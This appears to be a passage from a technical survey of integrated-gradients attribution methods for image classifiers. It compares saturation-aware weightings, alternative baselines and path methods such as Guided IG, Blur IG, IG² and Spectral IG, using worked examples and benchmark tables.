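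Sensitivity is weaker evidence, because a map that ignored the photograph altogether would get a perfect score. The left part also has an advantage in this test, because noise added to the input is multiplied by α along a straight path, as Myana and colleagues write out. With α* at 0.28, the left part's gradients come from pictures with at most 28% of the noise, while the right part's come from pictures with between 28% and all of it. The left part would therefore probably look more stable even if the gradients were equally smooth everywhere.

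Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for attributions and that their results need checking on other architectures, baselines and tasks. They recommend that users of IG compare the parts with the full map whenever the flat region contributes substantially.

### Measuring it for one picture

An average over 2,500 photographs doesn't settle whether the network treats a particular photograph like F or like G. The following procedure takes two runs of IG and a few extra forward passes:

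1. Plot the output curve, choose ψ and read off α*.
2. Run IG from the baseline to the faded picture at α*, then from the faded picture to the finished one, with enough steps for each run. The attributions should sum to the shares ψ and 1 − ψ of the total change in output.
3. Compute the ratio of the norms and the cosine similarity between the two maps. If the right part is small, the flat region hardly affects the map and there is no need to go on.
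4. Otherwise, pick a group of pixels with large negative attributions in the right part. Set them to their baseline values in the finished picture and record the change in the score. Do the same with a group of large positive ones.
5. Compare each change with the total that left IG and full IG assign to the group.

For pixel 2 in the two-pixel function, full IG predicts a rise of 2.4 and left IG predicts none. The observed rise is 2.4 for F and 0.03 for G. Results for photographs will rarely be this clear, because pixels interact and removing them damages the picture, so it helps to repeat the test with groups of pixels of different sizes.

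## Cutting off or re-weighting the flat region

Several methods keep the straight path of integrated gradients (IG) but ignore the gradients in the flat region, or give them less weight, so that the region doesn't dominate the attribution. These methods differ in how much weight they give each point on the path and in how they divide a change in output among the pixels.

The two-pixel function F from the previous section shows how much their results can differ. Its output rises from 0 to 1 by α = 0.2 and then stays at 1. The partial derivatives are 5 and 0 on the rising part, and 3 and −3 on the flat part.

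| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | What the sum equals for any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 3.4 | −2.4 | 1 | change in output |
| Left-IG, ψ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | ψ × change in output |
| Integrated decision gradients (IDG) | 5 | 0 | 5 | integral of the squared slope |
| IDGI | 1 | 0 | 1 | change in output |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform sampling | 1.54 | −1.44 | 0.1 | output at the input minus the average output on the path |
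| Entropy-regularised IG, τ = 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | change in output |

The attributions sum to the change in output for IG, IDGI and entropy-regularised IG. Only IG and path-sampled IG give pixel 2 a negative attribution. IG's values are right for F, but each method in the table gives the same values for the function G from the previous section as it does for F. The right answer for G is about (1, 0), so dropping the flat region amounts to assuming that the network behaves like G.

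### Stopping at the saturation point

Left-IG keeps only the left part of the integral, up to the saturation point, because Miglani and colleagues found that the later gradients made the ranking of the pixels worse. It leaves out the rest of the change in output, which is 10% if ψ is 90%, and anything the network does late in the path, so it misses pixels that matter only once the picture is fairly bright.

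The position of the cut, α*, depends on ψ. Walker and colleagues object that a weight of one before the cut and zero after it only roughly follows the output. A flat stretch before the cut still counts in full, and a small rise after it doesn't count at all.

Left-IG's attributions do keep their signs, however, and they are easy to interpret because they are the ordinary IG attributions of the faded picture at α*. That makes Left-IG a good first choice when the output curve rises once and then levels off. All the steps should go before α*, because later gradients don't contribute to the map.

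### Weighting by the slope of the output curve

Integrated decision gradients (IDG), from Walker and colleagues, replaces the cut with a weight that follows the output curve:

IDG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i × g'(α) dα

The weight g'(α) is the slope of the curve, so it is large during the jump and close to zero on any flat stretch. The program can compute it from the gradients it already has, without extra passes through the network.

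The weight satisfies the IDG paper's axiom that points with zero slope must contribute nothing. The paper's theorem states that IDG is the only path method that satisfies the axiom through such a weight, but the proof shows only that IDG satisfies it. Weighting by the square of the slope would also satisfy it.

They also claim that IDG keeps completeness if the output never falls. Adding up the pixels shows that it doesn't:

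Σ_i IDG_i = ∫₀¹ g'(α) × Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) ∂F/∂x_i dα = ∫₀¹ g'(α)² dα

For the two-pixel function, the slope is 5 over a fifth of the path, so the IDG attributions sum to 25 × 0.2 = 5, although the output changes by 1. The one-pixel function 5·min(x₁, 0.2), which never decreases, also has an IDG attribution of 5, so pixel 2 doesn't cause the mismatch.

The mistake in the proof comes after a change of variable from α to the output, β = g(α). Since dβ = g'(α) dα, the formula becomes

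IDG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dβ

which the proof treats as a path integral of the same form as IG. In a path integral, however, each partial derivative must be multiplied by the rate at which its pixel changes with the variable of integration. With β as that variable, the rate is (x_i − x'_i)/g'(α). Restoring the missing 1/g'(α) simply gives IG again, because the speed at which one moves along a path has no effect on a path integral.

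The size of IDG attributions depends on how steep the jump is. For the steep jump at α = 0.05 in the section on steps, they sum to about 33, again for an output change of 1. Comparing IDG values between pictures is therefore meaningless. Doubling the logit also quadruples them. Multiplying the map by the change in output and dividing it by ∫ g'(α)² dα makes the attributions sum to the change in output. For the two-pixel function this gives (1, 0), and the ranking of the pixels stays the same as long as the output rises overall.

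Rescaling doesn't help with curves that fall along part of the path. On a falling stretch, the slope and the partial derivative with respect to a pixel that lowers the score are both negative, so their product is positive. For F = −x, with x going from 0 to 1, the output changes by −1 but IDG gives x an attribution of +1. Weighting by the absolute value of the slope would give −1.

Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion.

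| Network | Test | IG | Left-IG | IDG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | insertion | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.592 |
| ResNet-101 | deletion | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| ResNet-152 | insertion | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-152 | deletion | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.118 |
| ResNeXt | insertion | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.324 |
| ResNeXt | deletion | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.068 |

IDG came first in every row and in two further tests that restore pixels to a blurred picture. But IG and Left-IG used 50 equal steps, while IDG used adaptive sampling, which puts most of its 50 gradients in the jump. In one of the paper's examples, IDG needed 600 equal steps to produce a map as good as the one from 50 adaptive steps.

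A separate test on ResNet-101 measured the effect of IDG's weights alone. With equal steps for both methods, IDG scored 0.546 on insertion and 0.135 on deletion, compared with 0.513 and 0.167 for IG, so the weights improved the scores by 0.033 and 0.032. Adaptive sampling then brought IDG to 0.586 and 0.110. In the main comparison, which also used equal steps, Left-IG improved on IG by 0.037 and 0.033.

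This comparison is rough because the IG scores differ slightly between the two tests. It suggests that most of IDG's lead over Left-IG comes from better-placed steps, and that Left-IG might score nearly as well with all 50 gradients before α*. IDG is most useful when the curve has one clear rise and only the ranking of the pixels matters.

### Sharing out the change at each step

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), from Yang and colleagues, works through the path one step at a time. Let d be the change in output over a step, and let ∂_iF be the partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i at the start of the step. IG multiplies ∂_iF by the actual change in pixel i, whereas IDGI multiplies it by the change pixel i would make in the shortest move that changes the output by d.

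The shortest move goes along the gradient. To a first approximation its length is d/‖∇F‖, so it changes pixel i by d × ∂_iF/‖∇F‖². Multiplying by ∂_iF and adding up the steps gives

IDGI_i = Σ_steps d × (∂_iF)² / Σ_k (∂_kF)²

The method divides each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared partial derivatives. This leaves out the part of each step that Yang and colleagues regard as noise.

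IDGI's shares in each step add up to 1, so the attributions always sum to the change in output, however few steps there are. The usual completeness check therefore can't show whether there are enough steps. If the path is divided into ten steps and the output jumps steeply at α = 0.05, nearly the whole change falls in the first step. IDGI then divides that change according to the gradient at the black image, before the jump has begun, and the sum is still exact. To check whether the number of steps is sufficient, one has to compare maps made with different numbers of steps.

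*Strengthening Interpretability* explains why IDGI needs small steps. The length d/‖∇F‖ comes from a Taylor approximation and not, as the original paper suggests, from its theorem about the two directions. The approximation is accurate only if the output changes little within the step. In the ten-step example, the slope at the black image is about 0.009. At that slope, the output would need about 110 path lengths to rise by 1, but it rises that much within the first tenth of the path. The study's experiments confirmed that IDGI is more sensitive to the number of steps than the methods it modifies.

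IDGI also loses the sign of each pixel's effect. Squared gradients are never negative, so at each step no pixel's share can have the opposite sign to the change in output. For the linear model F = x₁ − 0.5x₂, with both pixels going from 0 to 1, IG gives 1 and −0.5. IDGI divides the total change of 0.5 in the ratio 1 to 0.25, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, so x₂ gets a positive attribution even though increasing it lowers the output.

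Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, the axiom that the attributions for a weighted sum of models should equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. They consider this minor because people usually want to explain a single complex network rather than a combination of models. However, IDGI also gives wrong attributions in the example above, which is a single model.

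The factor x_i − x'_i is missing from the formula too. Suppose F = x₁ + 3x₂, and x₁ goes from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0. IG gives x₁ all the credit because only x₁ has changed, but IDGI gives 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂. For photographs, this means black pixels can receive credit even when the baseline is black, which IG doesn't allow. That may be useful, but the attributions no longer show how the differences from the baseline changed the score.

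There is good evidence that IDGI improves the ranking of pixels. Yang and colleagues tested it on 11 ImageNet networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photographs for each. Adding IDGI to IG raised the insertion score by 0.08 to 0.15, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 on InceptionV3, and improved all their other scores. *Strengthening Interpretability* repeated the experiments on ten of the networks and mostly got matching results.

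In 2026, Myana and colleagues ran a deletion test, which the original tests did not include. IDGI beat IG on all six networks they tested, three of which were vision transformers. On the transformer ViT-Base, the deletion score fell from 0.649 with IG to 0.494 with IDGI.

Yang and colleagues found that IDGI located objects clearly better than IG, but in the other group's 2026 tests, IDGI's maps overlapped less with the objects than those of any other method. On ResNet-101, the overlap was 0.021 for IDGI and 0.078 for IG, where 1 is a perfect match.

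The scoring probably explains the difference. The 2023 study compared each map with the object at that map's best cut-off. The 2026 study rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over fixed cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. IDGI puts much of its attribution on a few extreme pixels, so after rescaling, most of the object lies below even the lowest cut-off. An IDGI map will also look almost empty when displayed unless its highest values are capped first.

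### Weights that grow along the path

Kamalov and colleagues introduced path-weighted IG in 2025, in work on classifying dementia. It allows any non-negative weight w(α):

PWIG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ w(α) × ∂F/∂x_i dα

The attributions sum to ∫ w(α) g'(α) dα, which generally differs from the change in output. Left-IG is the special case where w drops from 1 to 0 at α*.

Their 2026 method, path-sampled IG, derives the weights from an argument about baselines. A black image is an arbitrary starting point, so they pick random points on the path as baselines and average the resulting IG maps. From a baseline at position s, IG covers the path from s to 1, so it includes the gradient at α only if s is below α. The weight of that gradient in the average is therefore the probability that s is below α. If all positions are equally likely, this probability is α itself:

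PS-IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F/∂x_i dα

A program can compute this integral directly, without any random sampling, at the same cost as IG.

These weights make the problem worse for a network that saturates early, because the first fifth of the path gets 4% of the total weight instead of 20%. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output on the path, and this difference is small when the output jumps early. In the two-pixel function the average is 0.9, so the attributions sum to only 0.1. Each map in the average is also a right IG map, as defined in the previous section, with the cut at a random point, and right IG had the worst scores in the 2020 measurements.

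Kamalov and colleagues argue that their weights filter out noise, particularly near the baseline. They model each gradient as a signal plus random noise that is equally strong everywhere on the path, and prove that under this assumption the variance of an attribution falls to a third of IG's. But much of the reduction comes from using smaller weights, since even halving every IG attribution would cut the variance to a quarter.

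Reducing the noise makes the map clearer only if the signal shrinks by less. If the signal is constant along the path, path-sampled IG reduces it to 50% and the typical size of the noise to 58%, so the map becomes noisier relative to its signal. The theorem also gives no reason to favour late gradients over early ones, because weights of 1 − α, which favour the start of the path, reduce the variance to a third as well.

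The experiments used three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients. The variance fell to about a third each time, which confirms the formula but doesn't show whether real networks fit the noise model.

For the two-pixel function, weights of 1 − α give attributions of (1.86, −0.96), which sum to 0.9. This weighting averages left IG over all possible cut points, and it reduces the flat region's contribution without removing the second pixel's negative attribution. It looks like a reasonable compromise for early jumps, but Kamalov and colleagues don't test it. Path-sampled IG itself suits the opposite case, where the output changes mainly near the input, as in the LSTM language model whose curves flattened only close to α = 1.

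### Entropy-regularised IG

Myana and colleagues also divide each step's change in output, d, among the pixels, but with shares that come from a softmax:

w_i = exp((∂_iF)²/τ) / Σ_k exp((∂_kF)²/τ)

ERIG_i = Σ_steps w_i × d

They want a map that changes little when the picture changes slightly, so they choose the most even shares (those with maximum entropy) that still give enough weight to the pixels with large derivatives. The temperature τ controls the balance. A very small τ gives the whole change to the pixel with the largest squared derivative, and a very large one divides it equally among all pixels. They found τ = 3 effective on several networks. Each step takes about 25% longer than in IG.

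As with IDGI, the sum is always exact, so it can't be used to check whether there are enough steps. The method also has the same problem with signs as IDGI. Every pixel gets a nonzero share, even if the model ignores it. On the rising part of the two-pixel function, pixel 2 has a derivative of zero but still gets 0.0002 of the change at τ = 3, and would get 0.27 at τ = 25.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the pixel values. If the same function took brightness values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all its derivatives would be 255 times smaller. At τ = 3, each pixel would then get almost exactly half of the change. IDGI's shares would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between derivatives. A temperature found for one pixel scale, or for logits rather than probabilities, therefore needs checking before reuse.

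Myana and colleagues compared their method with IG and IDGI, though not with IDG or Left-IG, on networks that include recent transformers.

| Network | Test | IG | IDGI | Entropy-regularised IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | insertion | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| ResNet-101 | deletion | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| ViT-Base | insertion | 0.535 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| ViT-Base | deletion | 0.649 | 0.494 | 0.490 |
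| DeiT3 (transformer) | insertion | 0.644 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | deletion | 0.679 | 0.562 | 0.556 |

The new method scores about the same as IDGI on these tests, as the paper notes. Its claimed advantage is stability. On ResNet-101, small random changes to the picture changed its map by at most 0.000086, while IG's map changed by up to 0.69, about 8,000 times as much.

That ratio is misleading because it doesn't account for the size of the attributions. Dividing the change in the map by the size of the map, and the change in the picture by the size of the picture, shrinks the advantage over IG to about 28 times on ResNet-101 and 4 times on ViT-Base. On a ViT fine-tuned on pet photographs, entropy-regularised IG had the worst relative score of all six methods. An infinite temperature would give every pixel the same attribution, making the map extremely stable but useless.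 Myana and colleagues warn that stability and low noise don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

They also report a more direct test on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds made of known parts. The test deletes one part at a time, records how much the logit drops, and compares the ranking of those drops with the ranking of the parts in the attribution map. Converted to rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the scores on ResNet-50 were 0.18 for IG, 0.23 for IDGI and 0.22 for entropy-regularised IG. On a vision transformer they were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.53. The transformer result is the best evidence for entropy-regularised IG. On ResNet-50, all three maps were poor guides to which parts affected the logit most.

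Myana and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost signs by multiplying each share by the sign of its partial derivative. On ResNet-101, the overlap with the object rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.700. This change wouldn't restore pixel 2's share in the two-pixel function either, because the output doesn't change in the flat region, so there is nothing to divide.

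Entropy-regularised IG is worth trying on transformers when a smooth map matters more than signed values. Otherwise, IDGI ranks the pixels about equally well and has no temperature parameter.

### Gradients near the baseline

IDG and path-sampled IG rest on opposite views of the early part of the path. Walker and colleagues hold that the most informative gradients lie in the jump, which often starts almost at the baseline. They support this with the test scores above and with maps they judged by eye, including the one at α = 0.02. Kamalov and colleagues hold that gradients near the baseline add noise. Their evidence is the variance theorem, but it assumes equal noise everywhere, so it cannot show that the early gradients are noisier.

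Myana and colleagues tested the second view more directly, with a temperature τ that falls from 10¹⁰ at the baseline to 10⁻¹⁰ at the input. Up to α = 0.2, τ is at least 10⁶, so all pixels get nearly equal shares of the early change and the map depends almost entirely on later gradients. Deletion scores worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on all six networks, although insertion scores improved on two.

This counts against the view that early gradients are mostly noise, but the test changed both the early and late temperatures. Near the input, τ is so small that a single pixel receives the whole change at each step, and that alone could spoil a map. A cleaner test would keep the late temperature at 3 and raise only the early one.

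The two views are easier to reconcile if the quality of a gradient depends on whether the output is changing at that point, rather than on how close the point is to the baseline. The average curve in the 2026 study also has a flat stretch before the jump. Gradients from that stretch could be noisy even if those from the jump, only slightly further along, are the best on the path. IDG, IDGI and entropy-regularised IG all give the first stretch little weight because the output hardly changes there.

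A flat start can also be an effect of the softmax, as in the earlier example with 1,000 classes, where the logit rose steadily from the beginning. Weighting by changes in probability would then discard gradients from a stretch where the logit was already rising. It's worth plotting the log-odds before choosing a method that weights by the output, to see whether they are flat early on too.

If the score jumps and then plateaus along the path, IG can be run separately on the stretch before the jump, the jump itself and the plateau. Each run is ordinary IG between two faded versions of the photograph. Removing each map's top-ranked pixels from the full photograph then shows which stretch identified the pixels that the score depends on.

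## Changing the baseline or the path

When a photograph is faded in from black, the network's score often jumps while the image is still very dark. Methods that give more weight to this part of the path therefore explain the prediction largely through the network's behaviour on dark images, which look little like most of its training data. One response is to start the path from a different image, and another is to take a different route to the photograph.

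### Whether the dark pictures are a problem

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the objection with a diagram in which the path from a zero baseline starts outside the region that contains the data. They point out that training does not constrain the gradients there. The diagram is a two-feature sketch rather than a measurement.

Sundararajan and colleagues replied that a good network should tolerate changes in brightness. Their own curves partly support this, since GoogLeNet's scores for most of the thirty photographs had nearly reached their final values at a fifth of the original brightness. But the objection concerns the darker part of the path, where the scores jump before flattening and the network can't yet fully recognise the picture. Tolerance also differs between networks. Hesse and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet lost accuracy sharply when they lowered the contrast.

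Another reply is that every explanation of this kind needs a reference input, and Sarpong and Commey agree that all additive attribution methods have one, explicitly or not. This justifies starting the path at a black image, but not using the dark images between it and the photograph. DeepLIFT, for example, compares the input with a reference without running the network on anything in between.

Some indirect evidence suggests that unnatural pictures are not the main cause of poor maps. Left IG, which takes all its gradients before the saturation point, ranked pixels better than full IG in tests by Miglani and colleagues. Enhanced IG and Manifold IG run the path through the internal space of a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures. Kim and colleagues compared both with IG on three networks and three datasets, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion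 area. Neither beat IG by more than about 0.01 in any of the nine combinations. However, the paths in both methods still started from black, and the tests use damaged pictures.

A direct test would be to retrain a network with strongly darkened photographs in its training set, then compare its output curves and maps with those of the original network. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

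### Baselines and their blind spots

IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x'_i, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution. This is deliberate, because the baseline represents missing information, which should get no credit. But a fixed baseline value can also carry information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, a baseline of zeros gives that reading no attribution, even though a level of zero would be fatal.

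In photographs, the result is colour blindness. A black baseline hides black pixels and a white one hides white pixels, even if they belong to the object. The alternatives have different blind spots:

| Baseline | Pixels with zero attribution | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white | those of that colour | can hide parts of the object |
| Maximum distance | none | still shows the picture's outlines |
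| Blurred copy | those that blurring leaves unchanged | favours edges and fine detail |
| Uniform noise | those that happen to match the noise | a single draw leaves artefacts |
| Photograph plus Gaussian noise | those where the noise is zero | still contains the photograph |
| Average over training photographs | no fixed colour | needs more gradients |

The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to fully dark or fully bright, whichever is further from its real value. Each pixel then differs from the baseline by at least half the brightness range. But the baseline is a harsh negative of the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information.

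For random baselines, the usual remedy is to average the maps from many draws. If the draws are training photographs, this gives expected gradients:

EG_i = average of (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i over random x' and α

Each gradient uses a new photograph and a new path position, so one sum approximates both averages. It converges more slowly than IG with the same number of gradients. (Averaging over faded copies of the input itself adds nothing new, because Kamalov and colleagues showed that it only re-weights the straight path.)

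Averaging over baselines doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model with weight w_i, the averaged attribution is w_i times the difference between x_i and the average baseline value, so a pixel equal to that average still gets zero attribution. Averaging a black-baseline map with a white-baseline map therefore moves the blind spot to mid-grey. In a deep network, the average gradients usually differ between the two paths, so mid-grey pixels keep some attribution, though the contributions from the two baselines can still partly cancel.

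Kapishnikov and colleagues tested IG with three baselines and measured how well its maps located annotated regions. Their score is the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Images and network | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random baselines, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
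| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinal photographs, Inception-v4 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on everyday photographs and worst on retinal photographs. This may be because retinal photographs usually have a black surround, which can receive attribution with a random baseline but not with a black one.

"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" compares more baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-ranked pixels from each and recording the drop in the logit. Training photographs and uniform noise beat most of the others, though the article doesn't name a best baseline. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so its result is further evidence that a baseline needn't look natural to give a useful ranking. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests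 that the test favours baselines that resemble its removal method.

### Where each baseline puts the jump

Nobody seems to have measured how the saturation point moves when only the baseline changes. The published curves for black and grey baselines come from different networks and photographs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the baseline's effect. Still, some shifts are easy to predict from the images along the path.

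When the path starts from uniform noise, the noise fades as the photograph brightens. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289. If the photograph's standard deviation is 0.225, the noise is about five times as strong as the photograph at α = 0.2, and the two don't become equal until α = 0.56. The jump should therefore come later than on a path from black, which has no noise to obscure the photograph. A path from another photograph passes through blends of the two, and its jump probably comes once the new photograph dominates.

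A blurred baseline may already show enough of the object to get a high score. The curve then starts well above zero, and IG explains only the remaining rise. If the baseline is the photograph plus mild Gaussian noise, the path may never leave the flat region, because every image on it is the photograph with at most mild noise. This baseline is therefore a poor choice for explaining the jump. Using it also makes IG similar to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

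Baselines can be compared on a given photograph by plotting an output curve for each and recording the curve's starting score and the position of its jump.

### Guided IG

Gradients can also be integrated along a curve. If γ(α) is the picture at position α on a path from x' to x, the attribution of pixel i is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × γ_i'(α) dα

where γ_i'(α) is the rate at which that pixel changes. The attributions still sum to F(x) − F(x'), because the total depends only on the two ends.

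Kapishnikov and colleagues had found that gradients stay large on stretches of the straight path where the directional derivative is close to zero. Ideally, a path would keep the sum of |∂F/∂x_i × γ_i'| as small as possible, but finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere. Guided IG approximates it one step at a time:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
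3. Move only those towards their final values, until the total remaining distance has fallen by the amount set for this step. If they all arrive first, select another group using the same gradient.
4. Add each moved pixel's change, multiplied by its derivative, to its attribution.
5. Compute a new gradient and repeat until the picture is complete.

This takes about as many gradients as IG, but they have to be computed one after another for each image because each new picture depends on the previous gradient.

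Guided IG can distinguish the two-pixel functions F and G from the section on measuring the flat region because it leaves the straight path, on which they are identical. IG gives (3.4, −2.4) for both, although removing pixel 2 hardly affects G. Guided IG gives G the attributions (1.03, −0.03). Pixel 2 has a derivative of zero at the start, so Guided IG moves it first, which barely changes the output. F still gets (3.4, −2.4), which is correct.

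The same rule can fail when two pixels are redundant. Take

H(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.1x₁ − x₂)

at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Either pixel alone is enough to bring the output to 1. IG gives 0.52 and 0.48. Guided IG moves pixel 2 first because its derivative is slightly smaller, and the output has reached 1 before pixel 1 moves at all. The attributions are 0 and 1, so the pixel with the weaker effect gets all the credit.

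Anchor points limit how far the path can stray from the straight line. K anchors divide the straight path into K + 1 equal segments, and Guided IG runs on each, so the path returns to the straight line K times. With 20 anchors, the attributions for H are 0.52 and 0.48 again. But for G they become about 1.51 and −0.51 if ties go to pixel 2, so some of the noise returns.

In the localisation test, with a black baseline, the best number of anchors depended on the images:

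| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the method seems to rely on anchors there, but they don't establish why. One possible reason is that a retina can show several signs of disease, each of which may be enough for the diagnosis. The anchored version did slightly better than IG, but the test used only 165 images, so that result is less certain than the poor result without anchors.

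They also ran a test without human annotations, which shows the model only the highlighted regions and records the probability it gives the class. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694, Guided IG without anchors 0.634 and Guided IG with 40 anchors 0.734. They suggest 20 anchors as a default, which is sensible because the unanchored version can fail badly.

The original Guided IG method moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives and tries to avoid high gradients. Sarpong and Commey reverse this in their survey, describing a method that avoids low-gradient regions and follows the steepest absolute derivative at each step. For H, anyone who implemented the method from their description would get (1, 0) instead of (0, 1).

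### Blur IG

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually reduces the blur. Large shapes become sharp before small ones, and every picture on the path is a blurred photograph. A straight path from a blurred baseline instead mixes the blurred and sharp pictures in changing proportions.

Blur IG can give attribution to pixels of any colour. For example, a black pixel near a bright object can get attribution because blurring turns it grey. But a pixel deep inside an evenly coloured area barely changes until the blur is wide enough to reach the area's edge. This probably explains why Kim and colleagues found Blur IG's maps concentrated along object outlines.

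In Kapishnikov and colleagues' localisation test, Blur IG scored only slightly higher than IG on ImageNet with Inception (0.662 to 0.655). The gap was wider on Open Images (0.619 to 0.557). In Kim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with InceptionV3, Blur IG improved the insertion area from 0.307 to 0.396 and the deletion area from 0.116 to 0.048. Insertion and deletion tests measure something different from localisation tests, and a map of outlines can rank influential pixels well without covering the object.

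### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build both the baseline and the path from the network's gradients. They begin with a reference photograph of another class, then change the input until the network represents it similarly:

1. Record the reference photograph's activations in the network's second-to-last layer.
2. Starting from the input, compute how each pixel affects the distance between the input's activations and the recorded ones.
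3. Change the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, store the new picture and repeat.
4. Use the last picture as the baseline and integrate the class score's gradients over the stored pictures.

Attributions computed with this baseline show what distinguishes the input from a picture of another class, which is a more specific comparison than one with a black image. Each step follows the gradient of the distance, so a pixel's attribution sums the products of that gradient and the gradient of the class score. The score falls quickly as the path leaves the input, so little of the path lies in the flat region.

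Their small example is max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). On the straight path from (0, 0), x₁ is always the larger term, so IG gives 3 and 0. The IG² path first lowers x₁ to 2, where the two terms are equal, then lowers both inputs together to the baseline (0, 1). If the inputs share credit equally on the second stretch, the attributions are 2 and 1. The Shapley–Shubik rule from the first section gives the same values with baseline (0, 0). The improvement comes from the path rather than the baseline, because a straight path from (0, 1) would still give 3 and 0.

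Zhuo and Ge report a localisation score of 0.805 for IG² on ImageNet, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG. In their deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and IG scored 0.205. But a method that used straight paths and photographs of other classes as baselines scored 0.116, so nearly all of the improvement in this test is possible without the new path.

They argue that their baseline stays close to natural images because it imitates the activations of a real photograph, but matching activations does not guarantee a natural picture. The procedure is nearly the same as the one used to create adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly to fool a network, except that it does not limit the size of the change. The choice of reference may also make the method fragile. In Kim and colleagues' tests with random references, IG² beat IG on ImageNet and on pet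 photographs but did much worse on flowers with all three networks.

### Spectral IG

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also adds coarse structure before fine detail, but it starts from a black image. It treats each colour channel as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between photograph and baseline as a sum of simple patterns:

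x − x' = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each pattern combines one vertical profile, u_k, with one horizontal profile, v_k, and σ_k gives its strength. The strongest patterns usually contain the large shapes, and the weakest contain texture and noise. Pattern k begins to appear at

s_k = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_k/σ₁)

and reaches full strength at s_k + ω. The overlap ω controls how many patterns grow together. At ω = 1 they all grow at the same rate, which gives ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

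With ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern is complete at α = 0.4, while a pattern with a tenth of its strength begins at α = 0.54. The decomposition is computed once per image, and the method took about 16% longer than integrated gradients (IG).

The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area on InceptionV3, so higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
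| IG | 0.192 | 0.344 | 0.255 |
| Guided IG | 0.303 | 0.359 | 0.261 |
| Blur IG | 0.347 | 0.525 | 0.256 |
| IG² | 0.257 | 0.427 | 0.082 |
| Spectral IG | 0.378 | 0.533 | 0.282 |

Across all three networks, Spectral IG had the best score in seven of nine combinations. Blur IG scored best on pets with ResNet18, by 0.546 to 0.521, and had the better deletion score in several other cases. Comparing Spectral IG with IG and Guided IG best isolates the effect of the path, because all three start from a zero baseline. The differences from Blur IG and IG² combine the effects of the path and the baseline.

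Kim and colleagues justify adding the strongest patterns first with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem from linear algebra. For a given number of patterns, the strongest ones give the closest possible approximation to x − x' in squared error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this justifies the order of the patterns but doesn't show that the attributions are faithful to the network. In a pilot study on text, where the strongest patterns lack the visual meaning they have in images, the method approached IG's performance only with a large overlap.

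### Other paths

Several other methods change the path in ways that suit different worries about the straight line:

- Adversarial Gradient Integration follows the steepest route from adversarial examples.
- Salient Manipulation Path searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels.
- Stick-breaking Path Integration averages over many random paths.
- Denoising Diffusion Path uses an image generator to keep the intermediate pictures realistic.
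- Manifold-Aligned Guided IG combines such a constraint with Guided IG's choice of pixels.

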